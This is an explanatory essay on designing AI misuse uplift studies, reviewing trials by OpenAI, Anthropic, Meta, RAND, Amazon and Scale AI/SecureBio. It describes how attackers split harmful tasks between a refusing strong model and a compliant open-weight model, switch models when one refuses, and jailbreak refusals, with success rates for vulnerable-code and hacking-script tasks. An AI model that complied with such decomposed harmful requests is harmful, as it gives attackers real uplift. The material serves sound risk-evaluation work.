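# Red-team study designs that let testers combine outside models and tools

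## What an uplift study measures and why the testers' other tools matter

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers usually give the model to one group, withhold it from another, set both the same task and compare the results. In AI safety, the task represents some kind of misuse, most often biological and sometimes a cyberattack, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how strongly to safeguard it. People intent on misuse would be unlikely to use only one model. They could also search the web, run code, install specialised software and ask other companies' models, and some studies now let their testers do the same. These studies are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret because any of several tools may account for a tester's success.

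### Benchmarks, red teaming and randomised trials

Uplift studies are the newest and most expensive of the common ways to look for misuse risk. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model answers without human participants and that is usually scored automatically. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model and compare the scores. But a benchmark score describes the model's output, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for people who run uplift trials, warns that a high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks.

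In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. One success proves that the behaviour is possible, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would get the same result or whether they would need the model to get it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether a user could act on it. They also note that published accounts rarely estimate what a motivated person could have done with web search alone.

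A randomised trial makes that comparison by assigning access to the model at random, so that the groups, or arms, are similar on average in skill and experience. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from access to the model, or partly from participants' expectations of it, since nobody can hide a chatbot from the person using it. A red-team study can also be randomised, with participants playing the adversary and a random draw deciding what each of them may use. Vaccaro and colleagues would add an arm in which the AI does the task alone, to catch cases where participants merely pass on the model's answer.

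Trials have their own limits. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Real attackers do not volunteer for experiments, so the studies use students and professionals instead and give them a task that resembles the dangerous one. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on routes that were not studied.

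### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Take one participant, one task and a toolkit B, meaning everything the participant may use: search, software, reference works, perhaps other AI models. There are two things that could happen. The participant could attempt the task with B, or with B plus the tested model M. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and only one of them ever comes about, so no experiment can observe the effect of M on a single person. An experiment can estimate the average effect, by giving B to one random group and B plus M to another. Write Y for the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and E for its expected value, which for such a task is simply the probability of success. The uplift of M over B is then

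$$U(M \mid B) = E[Y(B+M)] - E[Y(B)]$$

U can be negative. For a task that people either complete or fail, U equals the share of people who would succeed only with M, minus the share who would succeed only without it. An uplift of 30 percentage points could mean that M helped 30 people in every 100 succeed and caused none to fail, or that it helped 38 succeed and caused 8 to fail. It is impossible to tell which from the two averages.

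The plus sign means that participants can use the model, but some will ignore it, particularly if they have another one they like better. The guidelines recommend that the main analysis count everyone by the arm they joined, whether or not they used the model, and that the effect among actual users be estimated separately.

The invented numbers below illustrate how much the answer depends on B. They describe one model and one task, with three different toolkits.

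| Toolkit B | Success with B | Success with B plus M | Uplift of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Web search and outside model N | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Web search and specialised software | 22% | 65% | 43 points |

N already gives participants most of the help that M would give them, so adding M gains little. By contrast, novices get almost nothing out of the specialised software by themselves, but M can show them how to run it, and the two together do far better than either would alone. M is the same model in every row, so a statement that "the model's uplift is 30 points" is incomplete without the comparison condition. The guidelines offer a template for such claims that includes the comparison, along with the population, the AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome and the period of study.

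Some researchers define uplift as a ratio instead of the difference used in the formula above. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the AI by performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same with the probability that an attack succeeds. A ratio has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks with different scoring. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new ability.

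The toolkit limits how high a ratio of success rates can go. If a quarter of participants already succeed with B, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even if every participant succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and their example is a ratio of 5, which is impossible if more than a fifth of participants succeed with B. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives another reason to state added risk in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The difference in success rates is the safer measure for comparing toolkits, and a study that publishes both rates lets readers calculate the difference or the ratio.

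### Disputes over the word

Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. According to the guidelines, RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had in mind bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic used the word for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely used it, and then for changes between model versions rather than changes in human performance. "Uplift" figures from these four organisations would therefore measure quite different things.

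The word "uplift" is also open to objection because it presupposes improvement. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" for this reason. Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift study" because the field has settled on it, but they call it a misnomer, since access to AI does not raise performance in every such study. The objection does not apply to the formula as long as everyone remembers that U can be zero or negative.

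Even with a fixed formula, researchers have to decide what M should help with. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, separate generative uplift, where people use the model to make a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where they use it to improve a plan they already have. They estimate revisionist uplift by comparing the same people's plans before and after a second day of work with the model. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so B changed along with M, and the estimate mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day. The general advice in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is to define uplift using an explicit model of the risk, including who the actor is and what stands in their way.

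### Control condition and baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control condition and a baseline, which much of the literature conflates. The control condition is what the comparison arm of a study is allowed to use, and the researchers running the study choose it. A baseline is the reference point for judging whether an uplift is large, across studies or over time. It depends on the decision being made and may describe a toolkit that no participant had.

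OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots, as its decision baseline. A model reaches the middle of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help relative to unlimited use of those tools. Suppose a trial gives its control arm web search and outside model N, and finds that M adds 10 points, as in the second row of the table. If the 2021 tools would have given a 20% success rate, as in the top row, M adds 30 points over OpenAI's baseline. The trial's result is correct, but applying that result directly to the 2021 threshold would understate M's effect by two thirds.

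Someone else might care about the total change since 2021, with M and N both in people's hands. If B₀ is the old toolkit and B₁ is the control condition, that change is

$$E[Y(B_1+M)] - E[Y(B_0)] = U(M \mid B_1) + \big(E[Y(B_1)] - E[Y(B_0)]\big)$$

or 10 points plus 25, which makes 35. The trial measured the 10. The 25 is what N had contributed already, and finding it would take another arm with only the old tools, or evidence from elsewhere.

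Gupta and colleagues define material uplift relative to what people can achieve with other publicly available research and tools, and they gave their comparison group a conventional search engine. But in 2026 the publicly available tools include strong AI models from several companies. The definition is loose enough that a reader could take the baseline to be search alone or search plus every rival chatbot, and the two readings would lead to different thresholds.

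Developers' own policies have the same gap. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed them and found that companies do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains the most risk-enabling models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also lists human performance and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues gave an example from programming. Autocomplete existed before the coding assistant Copilot, so a measured gain from Copilot is always a gain over some earlier tool.

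### What counts as the tested model

M must be defined as exactly as B. In the narrowest sense, M is only the weights, the trained parameters that turn an input into an output. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in this sense as having no memory between calls and being unable to act. It acts only inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the tool calls it requests, and manages the input it receives at each step.

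Customers usually use a product in which the developer has combined a model's weights with hidden instructions, safety filters and often built-in search and code execution. Participants in an uplift trial usually get the same kind of product, and the developer can change any part of it without telling the researchers. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had planned a study around a public model, but after an update it refused more requests, and the interviewee had no way to get the earlier version back.

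On the broadest interpretation, an uplift study measures the model inside any scaffold that a user could build. No trial can cover all of these, because people keep building better scaffolds. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real misuse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that a restrictive harness can artificially limit a model's measured ability.

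The control arm depends on which of these readings is chosen. If M means the weights, code execution is part of B, and both arms should have it. If M means the product, built-in code execution is part of what the trial is testing, and the control arm doesn't need it. Suppose 20% of participants succeed with search, 32% with search and a separate code environment, and 50% with search and the product. The product's uplift is 50 minus 20, or 30 points. The weights' uplift is about 50 minus 32, or 18 points, assuming the separate environment is about as good as the built-in one.

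An experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues gives some idea of how much a model's surroundings can matter. They set AI agents four scientific tasks from astrophysics and genomics, most of which required the agent to find and operate a published specialist model. They varied the information given to the agent, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its own work, the time limit and the size of the underlying model, testing 432 combinations on each task. Information had the largest effect, ahead of both time and model size. More time helped only if the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. No humans took part, and the models were three sizes from one family, so the figures do not carry over to a misuse trial. Still, when an agent succeeds, a good part of the success may come from a user who knew what to tell it, even if observers credit the model.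 According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely say directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the underlying model.

### Three questions for studies with combined toolkits

It is not obvious which toolkit should stand in for B. A trial can only use tools that exist when it runs, but the decision may concern tools from 2021 or tools that people will have next year.

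The table shows that M's effect depends on the other tools. N cuts M's uplift from 30 points to 10, while the specialised software raises it to 43. A trial with only two arms, one with B and one with B plus M, would reveal neither change.

When people succeed with several tools at once, the share of the gain attributed to each tool can depend on the order in which the tools are added. Going from search alone to search with both M and N raises success from 20% to 55%, a joint gain of 35 percentage points. If M is added first, it accounts for 30 of those points and N for 5, whereas adding N first attributes 25 to N and 10 to M. Both calculations are correct, and the success rates alone are no basis for preferring either order.

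## Giving testers several models at once

Most uplift studies add one AI model to an otherwise ordinary toolkit. In the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, one group had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other had only the internet. Gupta and colleagues also tested a single model against a search engine. Real attackers face no such limit, and some researchers argue that developers who test models one at a time will underestimate what people can do with them. Their argument runs like this:

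1. People can divide some harmful tasks into parts, and the hardest parts often look harmless.
2. Models differ in what they can do and in what they refuse. The most capable models usually refuse openly harmful requests, while weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, often comply.
3. Attackers can get access to several models.
4. So a combination of models may succeed at a task that each of them fails alone, and tests of each model alone would miss this.

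In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) argue, with supporting experiments, that two safe models can be unsafe when used together. They call a model safe with respect to a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, which is how developers have traditionally tested for safety.

Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument only applies to attackers with limited abilities, since an attacker who could produce the harmful output unaided would gain nothing from a second model. The experiments therefore simulate automated attacks, in which a person settles on a strategy beforehand and the models do the rest. No human testers took part, so the results show what combined models can produce but do not estimate uplift for any group of people.

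### Success rates alone and in combination

The largest experiment concerned code with a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, or 300 cases, and counted an attempt as a success if the code worked and contained the flaw. They paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral.

They also tested each model alone in two ways, once with a single prompt and once with the work divided into parts that the same model then did. The second test is needed to tell whether a pair succeeded because it had two models or only because the work had been divided. The table gives the better of the two results for each open-weight model, then its result when paired with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude at the time. The numbers in the models' names are parameter counts in billions.

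| Open-weight model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain from adding Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Opus alone succeeded in 0% of cases and Llama 2 70B alone in 2.0%, but together they succeeded in 43%. A developer who tested only Opus would have concluded that it contributed nothing. Dividing the work into parts doesn't explain the increase. When Llama 2 70B did all the parts itself, its success rate rose only to 3.3%, and both Mistral models did worse when they worked this way.

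The attacker could have achieved most of the Mixtral and Opus pairing's success with Mixtral alone, which succeeded in a quarter of cases. Adding Opus raised the success rate by 6 points to 31.3%, a gain of only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the two results are treated as independent. Pairing Mixtral with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, gave 24.3%, slightly worse than Mixtral alone.

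Mixtral and Mistral 7B also don't fit the paper's title well, since a model that accomplishes a harmful task a quarter of the time is hardly safe by the definition above. The evidence for the strict claim, that models which fail alone can succeed together, comes from the three Llama models, one of which reached only 4% with Opus. Still, Mistral 7B doubled its success rate when paired with Opus, which matters more for a decision about releasing Opus than whether Mistral 7B counts as safe.

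The other experiments point the same way, with smaller or less certain gains in some cases:

- On 130 tasks that called for a hacking script, Mixtral succeeded in 10.8% of cases alone and 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B never exceeded 6.2% with any Claude model.
- On three sets of 100 requests for explicit images, a pair of image models succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases. The better single model managed 4%, 2% and 12%. The researchers graded these images themselves, without knowing how each was made.
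- On a test of manipulative social media posts, a pair again did better than either model alone, but GPT-4 played the part of the readers.

The hacking results are also a reason to test more than the most capable pair of models. Claude 3 Haiku scored 10.8% on its own, 13.1% with help from Opus, and 17.7% with Mixtral. These differences are small for 130 cases, but Mixtral complied with requests that the Claude models refused, which could make it a more useful partner than a stronger model. Opus and the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models responded 99% of the time.

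GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, and Opus wrote the problems, which may have favoured pairs that included Opus. Jones and colleagues accept both as limitations, but reply that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for errors in judging to explain. I think the more serious objection concerns refusals. The researchers made only limited attempts to get round Claude's refusals by rewording requests, a practice called jailbreaking, and they suspect that better attempts would have worked on some tasks. An attacker who is good at jailbreaking could then use the strong model alone. Jones and colleagues answer that combining models would still help attackers of fixed skill, and would help them more as jailbreaking gets harder.

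### Whether attackers use several models

Researchers don't need an experiment to show that attackers can reach several models, because many companies sell access and anyone can download an open-weight model without permission. It is less clear whether attackers combine them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company was increasingly banning groups that appeared to do so. An influence operation of probable Russian origin used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also found that it had already banned the group behind an operation that Anthropic had exposed.

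The evidence that attackers combine models is weaker in other cases. A cluster of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines, which ran products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs show that attackers as a group use several companies' tools, but not that any one attacker combined them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise says only that groups "may use different AI models at various points" in their work.

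Evidence that attackers used several models does not show how much they gained from them, so studies still need to measure uplift. In the 2025 cyber cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities beyond what they could get from public resources. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, had no control group, and could not see what the attackers did elsewhere. The cases also concern hacking, scams and propaganda, so they are weak evidence about how someone would misuse biology.

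### The pooled-access arm

A study with human participants can test combinations of models by including a pooled-access arm, in which people get several models and use them as they like. Ten models allow 1,023 selections of one or more, and no study could recruit a separate arm for each. In a pooled-access arm, participants look for useful combinations themselves, as an attacker would, but the researchers give up control over which models each person uses.

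*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 biology novices with and without AI models on eight benchmarks. Participants in the AI arm could use several models. The company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio led the study. All the tasks were "in silico", meaning that participants worked only on computers, answering questions and writing code.

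People in the treatment condition could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and other models through a single interface. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes up what it finds. People in the control condition could search the internet but not use language models, and had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. The interface logged its users' queries, but those logs would not show whether someone in the control condition had opened a chatbot elsewhere.

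The researchers split the 57 participants into two cohorts and assigned conditions differently in each. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, did the multiple-choice and written tasks over two months. They alternated between working with and without the models, in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a condition and a task.

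Having each participant alternate between tasks with and without a model lets researchers compare people with themselves, so a gifted participant cannot distort the result by landing in one arm. But what someone learns from a model in one task may help in a later task without it, which would shrink the measured uplift. Participants who have got used to having help may also put less effort into the control tasks, which would inflate the measured uplift. Randomly assigning different people to each arm avoids both problems but needs more participants, because people differ so much from one another.

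The headline figure of 57 participants is also misleading, because a ten-person cohort produced most of the data. Zhang and colleagues list the number of tasks in each benchmark and the number of participants per task. Multiplying these gives a total of 454 attempts, 394 of them by the ten-person cohort. Six of the eight benchmarks depend on those ten people. One of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, had only one participant per question, so people with and without models answered different questions. The 13-hour limit applied only to one long virology task. Four benchmarks, which together contain 168 of the 210 tasks, allowed an hour and a half per task.

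### What novices achieved with the bundle

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The adjusted accuracies were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models, a gain of about 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, but novices with several models still got most of the tasks wrong.

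The gain appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory troubleshooting, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. Participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes. On most benchmarks, the guesses of people with models improved over time, while those of the control group hardly changed.

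The exception was the 13-hour virology task, where the control condition scored 58.2% and the treatment condition 53.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Everyone doing this task had received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers, and Scale Labs in its summary of the study, suggest that this removed much of the work a model would have helped with. If so, the result shows how giving the comparison group better tools can reduce the measured uplift, in this case to nothing. There is no way to check this explanation, because nobody did the same task without the paper and the instructions to participants mistakenly omitted a required section.

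Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. Experts averaged 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, below the novices' 27.7% and 41.3%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison is uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models, while novices had models and up to 90 minutes. Novices would probably compare less well with experts who had the same time and models.

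The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, they scored 60.5% against 42.2%. But the average model alone only equalled assisted novices on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and on Humanity's Last Exam the novices' 27.8% beat even the best model's 21.1%. Comparing novices with the best of several models, chosen after seeing the scores, also favours the models, because participants had to decide beforehand which model to trust.

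The novices used the models poorly, whatever the reasons, so someone else might do better with the same bundle. A person who had copied the best model's answers would have beaten the average participant on several benchmarks. The scores also do not measure the ability to carry out an attack. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the study as a test of finding knowledge, reasoning and designing protocols, which leaves out physical work.

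In a much-repeated result, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Scale Labs describes this as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers". But the researchers had a language model look for complaints about refusals in participants' written comments rather than asking participants directly, and people may run into refusals without writing about them. The published percentages also fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so some participants probably appear more than once.

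If one model refuses a request, a tester in a pooled-access arm can ask another. When the researchers ran four of the models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. A lack of complaints therefore suggests that testers met little resistance from the bundle as a whole, which is what matters for an attacker who can switch models. It does not show that each company's safeguards failed.

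### The effect of the bundle and the effect of one model

Suppose one arm has the ordinary toolkit B and a set of models A, and the comparison arm has only B. The difference between their results is U(A | B), the earlier uplift formula with the set A in place of a single model. This is the effect of offering the whole set, under the study's rules, to people like the participants. It includes the help they got from each model, any gain from checking one model against another, and the time they lost deciding between them. Random assignment makes the estimate trustworthy even without a record of who used what. U(A | B) is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how much current AI models together add to web search.

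A study that gives testers several models at once can't establish how much any one of them contributes. In the previous section's invented example, a pooled-access study would measure only two success rates: 20% with search, and 55% with search, M and N, an uplift of 35 points. The results would be the same if M produced the whole uplift and N were useless, or the reverse. A company deciding whether to release M would learn very little, because the 35 points might be available without M, as much of Mixtral's success was available without Opus.

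The design also doesn't establish that several models are better than one, because Zhang and colleagues gave people many models or none and had no arm with a single model. Participants did compare answers, but by the researchers' count, about half of those with models (51.9%) expressed uncertainty about which answer to believe. One person noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and checked other sources, which took time but may have prevented an error. If novices are bad at judging which model is right, people given several models could even do worse than people given only the best one. Adding an arm with one model would test whether several are better than one, and a factorial design, which tests combinations of tools separately, would test whether adding each model helps.

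### Why usage records do not settle the matter

Researchers who run a pooled-access arm usually know which models people used, but they can't tell from message counts how much each model contributed to the uplift. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants spread their use widely, and the most-used model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 33.5% of all messages. Someone might send 20 messages to a model that keeps answering the wrong question, then get the answer from another model with one message. The automatic log also left out Deep Research, which people used on 37.5% of the tasks in the treatment condition.

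Comparing the success rates of people who preferred different models doesn't reliably show which model helps more, because people choose models for reasons that also affect their success. Suppose 100 people in one study arm can use either model M or model N. Half have experience with AI and succeed 70% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. If the two models are equally good but experienced people tend to prefer M, people who prefer M will tend to succeed more often than people who prefer N.

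| | People using M | Successes with M | People using N | Successes with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Inexperienced | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 31 (62%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Users of M succeed 24 percentage points more often, although M is no better than N. The entire gap comes from differences between the people who chose each model. This confounding can also make a model look worse than it is. If people ask a second model only when they are stuck, those who use two models will have harder problems on average, and the second model may appear to lower their success rate.

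In this example, a researcher could get the right answer by comparing experienced people with each other and inexperienced people with each other, because experience is the only difference between people and the researcher has recorded it. In a real study, people also differ in persistence, in how well they write prompts, and in how soon they notice that an answer is wrong. Some of these traits vary from task to task in the same person, so even comparing a person with themselves does not remove their effect. The same problem affects comparisons of heavy and light users. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial in which participants could switch freely between several companies' models, heavier use did not predict success. This does not prove that the models were useless to the people who relied on them most.

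Usage records are still worth keeping. Researchers can use them to check whether anyone used a given model, since an unused model is very unlikely to have helped, and whether participants strongly preferred one model, which would then be worth testing in its own arm in the next study. To estimate how much that model adds, researchers have to randomly assign who may use it.

### Models that arrive during a study

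If a study lasts months, its list of models will probably become outdated before it ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection for the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and Zhang and colleagues added it to the interface because a real attacker would have been able to use it. Only 11% of participants used it, or about six people if the percentage refers to all 57. The researchers found no significant effect on the results.

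With so few Opus 4 users, the study had little chance of detecting an effect from adding the model. If Opus 4 raised its users' success rate by 20 percentage points, a large improvement, and 11% of the people in an arm used it, the arm's average would rise by only about 2 points. A study this small could not reliably distinguish that increase from chance. The finding therefore suggests that the late addition did not drive the main result, but it is not evidence that Opus 4 performed about as well as the older models.

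When a bundle changes from A₁ to A₂, a study that pools all its data estimates a mixture. If w is the share of attempts that came before the change, and the conditions stay balanced over time, the result is

$$w\,U(A_1 \mid B) + (1-w)\,U(A_2 \mid B)$$

If the uplift is 20 points before the change and 40 points after it, with half the attempts in each period, the average is 30 points, which doesn't match the uplift of any toolkit participants had. The later figure would usually be more useful for a policy decision, since A₁ is already out of date, but it uses only half the data.

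The conditions also need to be balanced over time, because participants get better with practice and the search engine may change. If most of the control attempts come early and most of the attempts with models come late, the estimated effect of the models will include these other changes. The ten-person cohort alternated conditions, which gave some protection against this. Those participants also worked next on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks, so that a change midway would not mainly affect one benchmark.

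Researchers can avoid mixing results from different sets of models by fixing the list of models at the start and, where the companies allow it, the exact versions. The result then applies to one specific bundle, though attackers may have abandoned that bundle by the time of publication. Alternatively, researchers can add models as they appear, record the date and version of each, and compare the two conditions separately before and after every change. This comparison measures the effect of the enlarged bundle. The people who try a new model first are unlikely to be typical, so comparing them with everyone else would reintroduce selection bias.

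## What comparison groups have been allowed to use

Researchers running uplift studies have nearly always let the control group search the internet but not use AI models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes such a group in unusual detail. The table compares that study with a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, a red-team study by RAND, a cybersecurity trial that Meta ran for its Llama 3 model, three of Anthropic's trials, and the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues. The figures for the classroom exercise, the RAND study and Anthropic's trials before 2026 come from the Amazon paper's survey of earlier work.

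| Year | Study | Participants | Control toolkit | Treatment toolkit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Soice and colleagues | About three groups in a class | No control group | Chatbots | Chatbots gave relevant information; no estimate of uplift |
| 2024 | RAND | 15 teams | Internet | Internet and a language model | No significant difference in the viability of plans (p = 0.64) |
| 2024 | OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet without generative AI | Internet and GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
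| 2024 | Anthropic | 30 experts | No model | Claude 3, with or without safety training | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | Meta | 62 employees | Internet | Internet and Llama 3 405B | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 8 to 10 per group | No model | Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's performance |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 6 controls, 22 with a model | Internet | Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview | Mythos group significantly better than controls |
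| July 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Search engine | A pre-release Amazon model | Material uplift in one of four domains |

The Scale AI and SecureBio study and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had much the same kind of control group.

### The first control groups

Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to people without scientific training, who obtained information relevant to misuse. The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether the same people would have found as much with a search engine. That was plausible, since OpenAI's researchers later reviewed their own participants' search histories and concluded that dangerous material was easier to find online than they had expected.

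RAND's researchers randomly assigned 15 teams playing attackers to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly two times in three (p = 0.64). This gives no reason to believe the model had an effect, but with so few teams it is also weak evidence against one. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

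OpenAI recruited individuals instead of teams and gave them five research tasks to finish within five hours. Half were controls, who could use search engines, articles, online databases and what they already knew. The other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, so the trial probably understated what the full product could do.

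The experts, who made up half the sample, used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from the more compliant model rather than from their expertise. None of the differences remained significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if tested alone.

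About half of the students told OpenAI that they used language models every day, so "internet only" left those students with fewer tools than they normally used, even at the start of 2024. The trial estimated how much GPT-4 adds to the web for people who have had to give up AI. A student who already had another chatbot might have gained less from GPT-4.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta compared the same people's performance with and without its model. The 62 participants, all Meta employees, attempted one hacking challenge with the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Half of them had experience in offensive security. Neither half did significantly better with the model. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have raised the second score. Any difference in difficulty between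 the challenges could also have raised or lowered the measured uplift.

### Anthropic's control groups since 2024

Anthropic's 2024 trial divided 30 experts among three arms. It tested two versions of Claude 3, one with the usual safety training and one trained only to be helpful, so the third arm presumably had no model. In their main text, Gupta and colleagues say this trial and OpenAI's lacked control groups and randomisation. That is wrong about OpenAI's trial, which randomly assigned half its participants to the internet-only group, and Gupta and colleagues' own comparison table lists both as controlled trials.

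A laboratory trial with eight participants followed in 2025 and produced no evidence of uplift. That year, Anthropic reported the ratios for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 given in the table.

Anthropic's most informative comparison appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document published with the model to describe its tests. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview trained only to be helpful. Anthropic also ran the new model alone on the task five times, with software that let it use more tools.

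The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic writes that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet-only controls, but does not give their average in the text. Comparing the two model groups shows what the new model adds for people who would otherwise have the previous one, which on these figures is a reduction of 2.3 critical failures on average. No other study in the table has a comparison quite like this.

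I would not put much weight on the exact number. In an earlier trial, participants using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. That may be because they had four days to spend their 16 hours while the later groups had three, or it may be chance. Either way, something other than the model's quality seems able to shift these averages by about one failure. Some of the 2.3 could also reflect refusals, if the Opus 4.6 group's model had its usual safety training.

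The model alone averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it, which suggests that the biologists contributed little that the model could not. Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8 failures in the group with the model, so the control group's score could not have changed the verdict.

In a second trial for the same system card, ten biologists with Mythos Preview wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group without the model. Graders instead judged how much the model had helped and found the results consistent with those for earlier generations of Claude.

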